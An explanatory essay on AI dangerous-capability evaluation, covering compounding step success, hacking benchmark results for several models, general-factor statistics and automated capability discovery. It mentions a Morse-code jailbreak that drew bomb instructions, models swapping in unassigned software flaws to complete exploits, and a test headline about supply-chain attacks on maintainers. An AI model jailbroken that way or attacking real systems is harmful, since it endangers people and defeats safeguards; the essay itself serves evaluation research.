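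## Can a model look safe on separate tests and be dangerous in combination?

A model can look safe on separate tests and still be dangerous, because a small gain at every step of a long task can turn almost certain failure into regular success. Conversely, a model can do each step well separately but fail to combine them. Most of the recent evidence comes from hacking, where evaluators can test both the steps and the whole attack. Models that looked alike on the early steps differed greatly in how often they finished the attack.

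### How fast the combinations multiply

Suppose an evaluator lists 50 skills. Testing each separately takes 50 tests, but the skills form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 2,118,760 sets of five. At one minute per test, the sets of five alone would take about four years. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but the evaluator has to decide which to skip. Botanists faced the same problem with only six features of a flower.

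Long tasks also magnify differences between models, as five-digit answers did when every digit had to be right. If a task has $n$ independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability $p$, the model completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Success at each step | Ten steps | 32 steps | Ten steps, with one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 90% |
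| 95% | 60% | 19% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 99.9% |

Raising success at each step from 80% to 95% makes a model more than five times as likely to finish a ten-step task.

Real tasks rarely fit the formula exactly. As the last column shows, a model does much better if it notices that a step has failed and can try again. Retrying is easy when a program crashes on the attacker's own computer. It is harder in a laboratory, where a failed culture may waste a week, or on a network where a failed break-in alerts the defenders.

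Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose a model understands 80% of the systems it attacks well enough to complete every step, and fails every step on the rest. It scores 80% on each step and completes the whole task 80% of the time. Another model with the same scores might never complete the task, because it fails at least one step on every system. If a task has ten steps and a model scores 80% on each, its overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%. With scores of 95%, the range is still 50% to 95%.

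Alternative routes also help the attacker. If five independent routes each work 10% of the time, at least one works 41% of the time.

### Why one weak step may not be enough

An evaluator may judge a model safe because it nearly always fails at one necessary step. This reasoning is sound for a single attempt, since a model that passes a step 1% of the time can't complete the whole task more often than that. But if the model can easily make 100 independent attempts at the step, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once. A person, an ordinary program or another model may also do the step for it, or another route may avoid the step.

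Software can also make up for a model's weakness. In 2024, Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory errors from 5% to 71%. Anyone who had judged the model safe because it scored 5% would have been assuming that no user would build better tools.

### A theory of combined skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to predict how a model's ability to combine skills grows with its size. They treat language as a huge collection of short texts, each requiring several randomly chosen skills to understand. One skill might be working out what a pronoun refers to, and another might be knowing how city councils behave. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that require that skill. Its competence at a pair of skills is the share it answers correctly about texts that require both.

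Arora and Goyal's argument relies on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error at predicting text to its size and the amount of its training data. Some of that error is unavoidable, because a writer could always have chosen different words. In one well-known formula, the avoidable part roughly halves when the model and its data both become ten times as large ($10^{0.28} \approx 1.9$). Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes in understanding fall at the same rate.

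Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of texts. It then makes errors on at most 20% of pairs of those texts. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the error rate, the larger model does at least as well on pairs as the smaller one did on single texts. A pair of texts requires twice as many skills, and Arora and Goyal use this to show that the larger model should be at least as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the result to sets of four skills.

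The number of skills a model can combine at once should therefore double each time the model and its training data both grow tenfold, which takes about 100 times as much computation. The number of possible combinations grows much faster. With 50 skills, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 230,300 possible sets of four.

Most of those combinations can't appear in the training data, because 10,000 skills form over 400 trillion sets of four. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be handling many that were missing from that data.

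The theory gives a minimum under strong assumptions and doesn't identify which combinations a model will master. It also concerns answering questions about texts like those the model was trained on, which is very different from carrying out a series of actions.

Researchers tested the prediction with Skill-Mix, which asks a model to write a very short passage on a given topic using several skills at once. A program picks the skills at random from a list of 101 in areas such as rhetoric, logic and common sense. GPT-4 could combine five or six, while the smaller LLaMA-2-70B struggled with three. This fits the theory's claim that larger models can combine more skills, but comparing a few models can't confirm the rate of doubling.

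In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) then tested whether a small model could learn to combine skills. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on passages written by GPT-4 that each used up to three skills, and tested it on combinations of up to five. During training, the model had seen the skills in the main test one at a time but never in combination.

| Fine-tuning | One skill | Three skills | Five skills |
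|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4% | 0% |
| Passages with one skill | 87% | 5% | 0% |
| Passages with one to three skills | 96% | 37% | 2% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's score on single skills but barely changed its score on sets of three. Training on combinations then raised its score on sets of three about sevenfold, while its single-skill score rose only from 87% to 96%. A tester who measured skills one at a time would have missed most of that change. If she had multiplied the separate scores, she would have overestimated the model's score on sets of three at 88% ($0.96^3$), when Zhao and colleagues measured 37%, apparently because fitting three skills into two sentences is a separate skill.

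These models are small by current standards, and writing a clever paragraph is harmless. In May 2026, two new benchmarks let researchers study the same question on a dangerous task.

### Would the lower rungs have forecast the top one?

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of exploiting a software flaw into 16 sub-abilities on five rungs. On the lowest rung, a model only has to make the program run the faulty code. Further up, it has to get past the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a flaw in one part of the program from giving control of the rest. On the highest rung, it can make the program run any code it supplies.

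They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers, along with the fix for each. The table shows the number of flaws for which each model reached each rung in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Gained control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
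| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Four other public models | 38–41 | 5–16 | 0–3 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues count 21 complete exploits for Mythos Preview when they include a second set of runs, in which software coached the model. GPT-5.5 completed one or two, depending on the version of the results, and only with OpenAI's own scaffold. The gap is much smaller in average scores. The Decoder reports 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, a ratio of less than two.

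Results on the lowest rung would not have helped a forecaster, because every model reached it on nearly every flaw. Results on the middle rung put the public models in the wrong order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best there but never escaped the sandbox, whereas GPT-5.5 escaped twice.

Suppose a forecaster had seen Mythos Preview's results only up to control inside the sandbox, and had used the public models' record to predict how often it would gain control outside. Those models had gained control inside the sandbox 54 times and outside it twice, or about 4% as often. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 35 flaws would have led to about one escape, but there were 21. The forecaster would have had some warning of a change, because 35 was already more than twice the best public score, but could not have told from these results how large the change was.

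Expert judgement was also unreliable in at least one case. Lee had privately discussed a plan for one of the exploits with another specialist, and they had dismissed it as too complex to carry out reliably, but Mythos Preview carried it out.

Lee and Brumley think the public models lacked the right kind of reasoning rather than time, since many stopped with much of their allowance unused. Coaching raised GPT-5.5's count on the middle rung from 13 to 22 but halved Gemini's, and no public model completed an exploit even with coaching. OpenAI's scaffold added one sub-ability on one flaw. Naptime had made a much larger difference on an easier test, so a scaffold may make up for a missing tool more easily than for missing reasoning.

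OpenAI's models caught up within months. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. In the security vendor Penligent's table of OpenAI's figures, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% on an internal version of the benchmark dated June to August 2026. The perfect public score therefore doesn't mean the model can exploit every browser flaw.

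### When the model takes another route

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received an input that triggers it and had two hours to build an exploit that retrieved a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and its earlier model, Opus 4.6, 15 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, 54 times, so both companies' models improved.

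Mythos Preview retrieved the text 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one it was given, and Wang and colleagues did not count those as successes. GPT-5.5 also used a different flaw in 90 of the 210 cases where it retrieved the text. Usually the model found a more useful flaw while studying the assigned one. Occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as unusable and searched for another. An evaluator who had correctly shown that the model couldn't exploit a particular flaw would have been wrong to call the target safe.

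Different models also solved different tasks. In the two-hour runs, all the models together solved 190 tasks, 33 more than Mythos Preview alone. Adding some six-hour runs raised the total to 239. In the six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview kept completing exploits well after the second hour. An attacker with several models and more time could therefore do considerably more than the best single model did in two hours.

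The main test left standard defences switched off. When the researchers switched them on and repeated the successful tasks, the defences stopped most of the exploits. Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes, GPT-5.5 kept 21 of 120, GPT-5.4 kept three of 54 and Opus 4.6 kept none. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 grew from about threefold to fifteenfold, as one would expect if each defence adds steps to the task, since longer tasks magnify differences between models.

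### Attacking a whole network

An exploit is one part of most attacks. In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on separate puzzles and on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. It took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never took over the network.

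If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time. Such a model would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky, but some later steps may also be harder. Either way, its average of half the steps was a poor guide to how close the next model would be to finishing.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. If the steps are independent, the success rate at each step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to produce that improvement. Few tests of a single step are precise enough to detect so small a change.

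The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 never completed Cooling Tower and completed The Last Ones three times. The two models scored almost the same on AISI's six longest separate tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five. With ten attempts per simulation, chance could explain the difference in the simulation results. But even if the difference is real, the separate tasks could not have revealed it, because both models scored near the maximum.

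Results also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models on the same two simulations. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who sets a low token limit might see a model stop partway and wrongly conclude that it could go no further.

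Separate tests can also overstate what a model can do. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, describes a model that could exploit widely used systems but had trouble coordinating an attack and reasoning consistently over a long task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next model solved 20 of 22 single-skill tasks at least once. Its average success rate on multi-step scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On real software and hardware with no planted flaws, it solved 39% of the hard tasks and none of the hardest.

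The same two models differ more sharply on AISI's latest simulation, Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". A doubling on Irregular's scenarios would not have led anyone to predict a change from never solving Zero Energy to solving it in every completed run.

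Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. It cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. The missing security team could matter a great deal, because each step of an attack gives defenders another chance to notice it. If they had an independent 5% chance of detecting each step of a 32-step attack, they would detect 81% of attacks before the end.

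## Does one general ability underlie the rest, leaving nothing to miss?

One general factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models on current benchmarks, so a model with an unlisted advantage will often stand out on ordinary tests. But the factor leaves some differences unexplained, and researchers can measure its influence only on abilities that someone has tested.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If the same held for every ability, a model that was dangerous in a way evaluators hadn't listed would already look exceptional at science, mathematics and programming, so gaps in their list would matter much less. Mythos Preview fits this pattern, because its sharp improvement in hacking came with a faster rise in Anthropic's index of general capability.

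### How many scores become one number

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this.

Researchers look for such a factor in two main ways. In principal component analysis, they rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. They then treat each model as a point in a space with one dimension per test. The first principal component is the straight line through this cloud of points along which the models are most spread out. If $n$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of the total variance is

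$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

With twelve unrelated tests, the share is only 8%. If every pair correlates at 0.79, it is 81%.

Factor analysis begins with an assumption about how scores arise. With a single factor, a model's score on test $j$ is

$$z_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $f$ is the general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever affects that test alone. Principal components mix some of this remainder with the shared part, while factor analysis keeps the two separate. The remainder matters for safety because a skill that only one test measures ends up in $\varepsilon_j$, along with luck and wrongly marked answers.

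Researchers also have to decide how many dimensions to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps a dimension only if it is larger than the corresponding one in at least 95% of random tables of the same size.

### How dominant is the general factor?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, as much as 9.53 separate benchmarks would contribute. The cut-off from parallel analysis, which compares components with those from random data, was 1.79. The second component explained less variance than a single benchmark would contribute and did not pass parallel analysis.

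Four of the benchmarks represent paid work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks. Zhu had decided in advance what would count as a separate economic factor, and the four benchmarks did not form one.

Other studies have found a similarly dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report that one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, though up to three components explain more variance than would be expected from random data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a borderline second one, which seems to distinguish models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. In human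 tests, the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

Zhu also tested whether a single number loses useful information. He left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

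This result holds for linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Tree methods, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted worse with three factors than with the single average. They also fitted the data worse to begin with, so the linear result should probably count for more, although Zhu's plan didn't specify which method to use. The three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work.

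One benchmark can therefore contain information that the general factor misses without adding a dimension large enough to pass a statistical test. In Zhu's data, a skill measured by one benchmark and unrelated to the other eleven would form a component with an eigenvalue of 1. Parallel analysis would reject it because the cut-off for a second component was 1.57.

### Newer and larger models are better at almost everything

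A general factor partly reflects which models researchers compare. If a table contains models from several years, the newer ones will beat the older ones on nearly every test. Scores on different tests will then correlate strongly even if models of the same age have different strengths.

In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor's scores. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true change could be zero.

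Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest dimension shrank from the equivalent of 11.70 tasks to 9.34, and parallel analysis supported six dimensions instead of five. Kearns concludes that the general factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. But size is also a cause of ability, so removing its effect discards some real differences between models. The results show that an evaluator who knows a model's size already has some of the information its general score would provide.

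Krakauer instead grouped models by period and measured the first component within each group, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

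The last period includes the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models were becoming more specialised. Four models are far too few to establish this, and he says that the second dimension in this group remains unconfirmed. A stronger comparison adds a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science, and has seven models in each of the two middle periods. The share fell from 92% to 77% between those periods. When Krakauer pooled all the models on the original four tests, the share stayed above 90%.

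Even the fall to 77% may not be due to specialisation. The earlier period lasted about a year and the later one six months, so steady progress had more time to inflate the earlier correlations. Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test, which weakens correlations without any change in what the models can do.

Krakauer also finds that after he removes the first component from the five tests, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders are negative, and he suggests that models trade one ability for another. But those correlations average −0.24, and arithmetic alone would make the average about −0.25. When five tests depend about equally on the first component, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation negative. The pattern among the remainders is more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated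 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, as one would expect if the general factor concealed some narrower abilities.

### What a dominant factor can hide

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without a single underlying ability, if each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 70 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 49 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about $49/70 = 0.7$. With twelve such tests, the first component would explain about 73% of the variance, close to what researchers find for AI models, even though the skills are unrelated. A model could then acquire one dangerous skill while its general score barely changed.

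Nobody has shown that AI models work this way, and a real shared cause, such as better training, would produce the same statistics. The size of the first component therefore can't show whether one general ability underlies the rest.

Researchers also can't find a dimension that none of their tests measure. The apes and children who scored equally on physical tasks differed greatly once the experimenters added social ones. Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible AI example when they gave models a visual puzzle test adapted from human intelligence testing. Scores on it correlated at 0.87 with another test of abstract visual reasoning, ARC-AGI 2, but at only 0.09 with average performance on ordinary benchmarks. The 0.87 figure comes from just six models, so the true correlation may be weaker. But if the low correlation with the average is right, someone who saw only the ordinary benchmarks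 would have learned almost nothing about how well a model solved these puzzles.

An ability that every model lacks has the same statistical effect as one that nobody tests. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything. The scores start to vary only when a model succeeds, and by then that model already has the ability.

The amount of variance on a dimension also doesn't measure how much harm it could do, because that amount depends on which tests people have chosen to write. If one of twelve unrelated tests measured code-breaking, that ability would account for 8% of the variance. If researchers added 38 tests of other skills, its share would fall to 2%, although the models would be just as good at breaking codes and could do just as much harm.

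### Do bird beaks stay on one axis?

Biologists can check how far evolution departs from a main axis over a much longer period. In *Innovation and elaboration on the avian tree of life*, Guillerme, Bright and colleagues (2023) used three-dimensional scans of beaks from 8,748 species, about 85% of living birds. They summarised each beak's shape, ignoring its size, with eight measurements. They then estimated the main axis of beak evolution for all birds together and for each of 27 orders (large groups such as parrots). For all birds together, the axis runs from short, deep, wide beaks to long, shallow, narrow ones.

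For each species, the biologists calculated how far it lies along an axis, called its projection, and how far it lies away from the axis. Suppose that two measurements are enough to describe a beak and that the main axis points in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. A species that differs from the average by 3 units on the first measurement and 1 on the second has a projection of

$$3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3.$$

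The square of the beak's distance from the average is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, so by Pythagoras's theorem its distance from the axis is $\sqrt{10 - 3^2} = 1$. The beak is mostly a more extreme version of a familiar shape, with a small departure in a new direction. Guillerme and colleagues call change along the axis elaboration and change away from it innovation.

Within their own orders, species mostly varied along the main axis. But distance from the axis better predicted how unusual a beak was compared with those of all birds. It explained 41% of the variation on its own, while position along the axis explained 32%. Species further along the axis also tended to be further from it.

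The orders followed the class-wide axis much less. In 15 of the 27, the order's own axis ran more across the class-wide axis than along it. The median angle between the two was 68°. At that angle, a beak that moves 1 unit along its order's axis moves only 0.37 units along the class-wide axis and 0.93 units at right angles to it. Hawks and their relatives, for example, vary mainly in a direction that is secondary for birds as a whole.

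These angles probably exaggerate how far the orders departed from the class-wide axis. Two directions chosen at random in eight dimensions are typically about 75° apart, so a poorly measured axis will tend to look unrelated to the class-wide one. Only eight orders differed from the class-wide axis with a probability above 99%. Still, those eight show that the main axis of a whole group can describe some of its branches poorly.

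A main axis can also reflect a difference between groups, even when members of each group hardly differ along it. In the order that contains swifts and hummingbirds, the main axis runs from the swifts' short, wide beaks to the hummingbirds' long, narrow ones, but neither family varies along that line. Similarly, when researchers pool several generations of AI models, the main axis may separate old models from new ones, and an evaluator may learn little from it about how two current models differ.

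The study supports a limited point about forecasting. Someone who knew only an order's main axis would have predicted the typical beak of its next species fairly well, but would have done worse at predicting the most unusual beaks and the direction of a new order. The comparison with AI is imperfect because beak shape is not an advantage in itself, and benchmark rankings do not influence how birds evolve.

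### How useful is the general factor to an evaluator?

The general factor is most useful as a warning. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index that can track models over several years, even after some of the tests become too easy. Almost every leading model sets a new record on such an index, so a high score alone is not very informative. A rise well above the trend is more informative, and for Mythos Preview it would have been a good reason to test everything again.

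An evaluator who examines only the models with the highest general scores will miss some that excel at a particular ability. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with its index of general capability, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Suppose the evaluator thoroughly examines only the top 10% of models by general score. If scores follow a bell curve and an ability correlates with the index at 0.90, she will examine about 69% of the models in the top 10% for that ability. At a correlation of 0.46, she will examine only about 30%. These figures may be too high for an ability that evaluators haven't listed, because each benchmark was itself part of the index, which tends to raise its correlation.

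The general factor is much less useful for working out what has changed. Anthropic knew in April that Mythos Preview was good at mathematics, but nobody would know from a mathematics score to check ciphers. A general score can also overstate a particular danger. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical and biological risks, compares models' accuracy on its full bank of 3,773 questions with their accuracy on a smaller set about enabling knowledge. Accuracy was lower on the smaller set by as much as 16.8 percentage points for one model and 14.8 for another. Part of the drop may be because the smaller set is harder.

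An evaluator will learn more from the gap between a model's actual score on a test and the score its other results predict. This gap is much like a beak's distance from the main axis. Zhu's three factors explained 88% of the variance on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Yet Grok 4.3 in its non-reasoning setting scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below its own. An evaluator who found a gap of that size on a test of hacking or biology would know where to look next.

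## Which methods can find abilities that nobody listed?

Evaluators can search for a model's unlisted abilities by having another model invent tests for it, letting experts explore it, giving it a whole real-world job, or watching what people use it for. These methods have found things that fixed tests missed, but few of the published finds are dangerous abilities that nobody had thought of. A quick search can cover thousands of tasks but none in depth, and a realistic test can examine only a few. After release, users will probably find much of what evaluators missed.

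### One model invents tests for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one language model, the scientist, to probe another, the subject. The search starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!", and then runs in a loop:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score its answers.
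2. The scientist checks the program for errors, sees how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it seems "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks, and either a program or a judging model marks the answers. The archive records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

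With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. Software sorted them into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal texts. Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results, and these reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge agreed fairly well with the reviewers' marking, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a score of 1 means the judge identifies every real success and no false ones). It slightly overcounted successes, and it agreed less with the reviewers on tasks they rated very difficult.

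The search found that GPT-4o could solve a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online, yet failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. When they used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, it came up with 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups. Many were stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. The results therefore depend heavily on which model runs the search, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

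Some of their showcased results were misjudged, so people still have to read the surprising ones. In one "success", GPT-4o had to describe a solid from its front, side and top views, and answered that it was a square pyramid. But the side view has a rectangle beneath the triangle, which a plain pyramid would not have. In one "failure", GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, but a program that followed the steps literally would have done the same, because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog".

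None of the examples that Lu and colleagues highlight is dangerous, which is unsurprising for a model from 2024 answering short questions. It would be hard for this method to find a dangerous ability that shows only in long tasks. The search did turn up cryptography, in the form of a cipher made of colour words, but Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost as much as a million of the search's ten-cent tasks. An automated search is better suited to showing that a model is oddly good at a subject that existing evaluations leave out, which people can then investigate properly.

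Later versions of the idea have had other aims. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had a model divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 abilities, then write 8,529 tasks to test them. To save money, their method can test only some of the abilities and estimate the rest, on the assumption that a model does about equally well at abilities with similar descriptions. That is reasonable for mapping a known subject, but the estimates would tend to hide an ability that stands out from similar ones, which is what an evaluator looking for surprises wants to find.

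Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, vary both the models and the tasks. They create new models by blending the weights of existing ones and adding noise, while a larger model writes harder tasks when the current ones become easy. Their goal is to build better models rather than audit them. On average, eight of their small models together solved about 10% more benchmark questions than one large model, counting a question as solved if any of the eight got it right. Most of this advantage seems to come from having eight tries, because the eight models solved only about 2% more than a single small model given eight tries.

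Blending still matters to evaluators because anyone can blend models whose weights are public, and tests of each model on its own may miss what a blend can do. The task-writing loop would be of limited help in finding these missed abilities, because it discards any task that no current model can solve.

### How much has a search missed?

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, so there were more to find. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Most of the information about that number comes from the rare species in the sample. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), statisticians have applied similar reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary, and their models were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 words that he never used in his works.

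One simple estimate comes from Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good. If a sample contains $n$ observations and $\Phi_1$ kinds that appeared exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next observation is a new kind}) \approx \frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

Suppose 5,000 exploratory tasks reveal many kinds of ability, and 25 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next task reveals a new kind is about $25/5{,}000$, or 0.5%.

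This is because, if the tasks came in random order, each of the 5,000 was equally likely to come last. The last task would have revealed a new kind of ability only if no other task had revealed the same kind, which is true of exactly 25 tasks. The last task therefore had a 25 in 5,000 chance of revealing a new kind, and the next task has almost the same chance.

An extension of the estimate predicts how many new kinds a longer search would find. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as the Good-Toulmin estimate. For a further search that is a fraction $t$ as long as the first, it begins

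$$\Phi_1 t - \Phi_2 t^2 + \dots,$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. If ten kinds appeared twice, another 500 tasks ($t = 0.1$) should reveal about $2.5 - 0.1 = 2.4$ new kinds.

Software testers already use this reasoning. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to find errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will, because an error would be a new kind of behaviour and most new kinds of behaviour are not errors. In the same way, if none of the 5,000 tasks revealed a dangerous ability, the chance that the next task will is at most about 0.5%.

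All this holds only if the tasks are drawn independently from a single source, a condition that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also sets for the estimate. An ecologist who traps only at night can estimate the chance of catching a new moth species the next night, but she learns nothing about day-flying butterflies. Likewise, we learn little from a curious tester's five thousand tasks about what a criminal would try, or what the same model could do with a better scaffold.

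Lu and colleagues' search breaks this condition in two ways, because each proposal depends on what is already in the archive and the filter removes repeats. The estimate would also depend on what counts as a "kind". If each of the 1,330 tasks in the archive is its own kind, every kind appeared once and the estimate is 100%. If each of the 25 groups is a kind, the estimate is zero, because the sorting software forms a group only from several tasks and so no kind appeared just once. An evaluator who wants a usable number should define the kinds first, then draw tasks at random from a fixed source, such as a large collection of real user requests.

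Marking errors can also distort the estimate. A judge that wrongly passes one task in 200 will produce about 25 false successes in 5,000 tasks, which could account for all 25 of the abilities that appeared once. Even if the 0.5% estimate were correct, a popular model that received a million requests a day from the same source as the test tasks would get about 5,000 a day involving a kind of ability that the testers had never seen.

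### Experts and whole jobs

In expert exploration, often called red-teaming, specialists get some weeks of access to the model, preferably without its usual refusals, and report what they managed to get it to do. They can follow up an odd result, as Anthropic's researcher did by urging Mythos Preview to continue after it dismissed the attack on AES as hopeless. Exploration therefore helps with under-elicitation as well as missing dimensions. But experts notice what their training has prepared them to notice, so a virologist, for example, is unlikely to try a lattice problem.

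The most dangerous discoveries may also be simple combinations of abilities. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions an AI system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. Reading Morse code and knowing about explosives were both unremarkable abilities, and an expert on either would have had little reason to test them together.

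Another method is to give a model one long, realistic job and study everything it does. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in how the agent handled certificates, a privacy policy, questionnaires and Apple's review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of an avoidable mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details.

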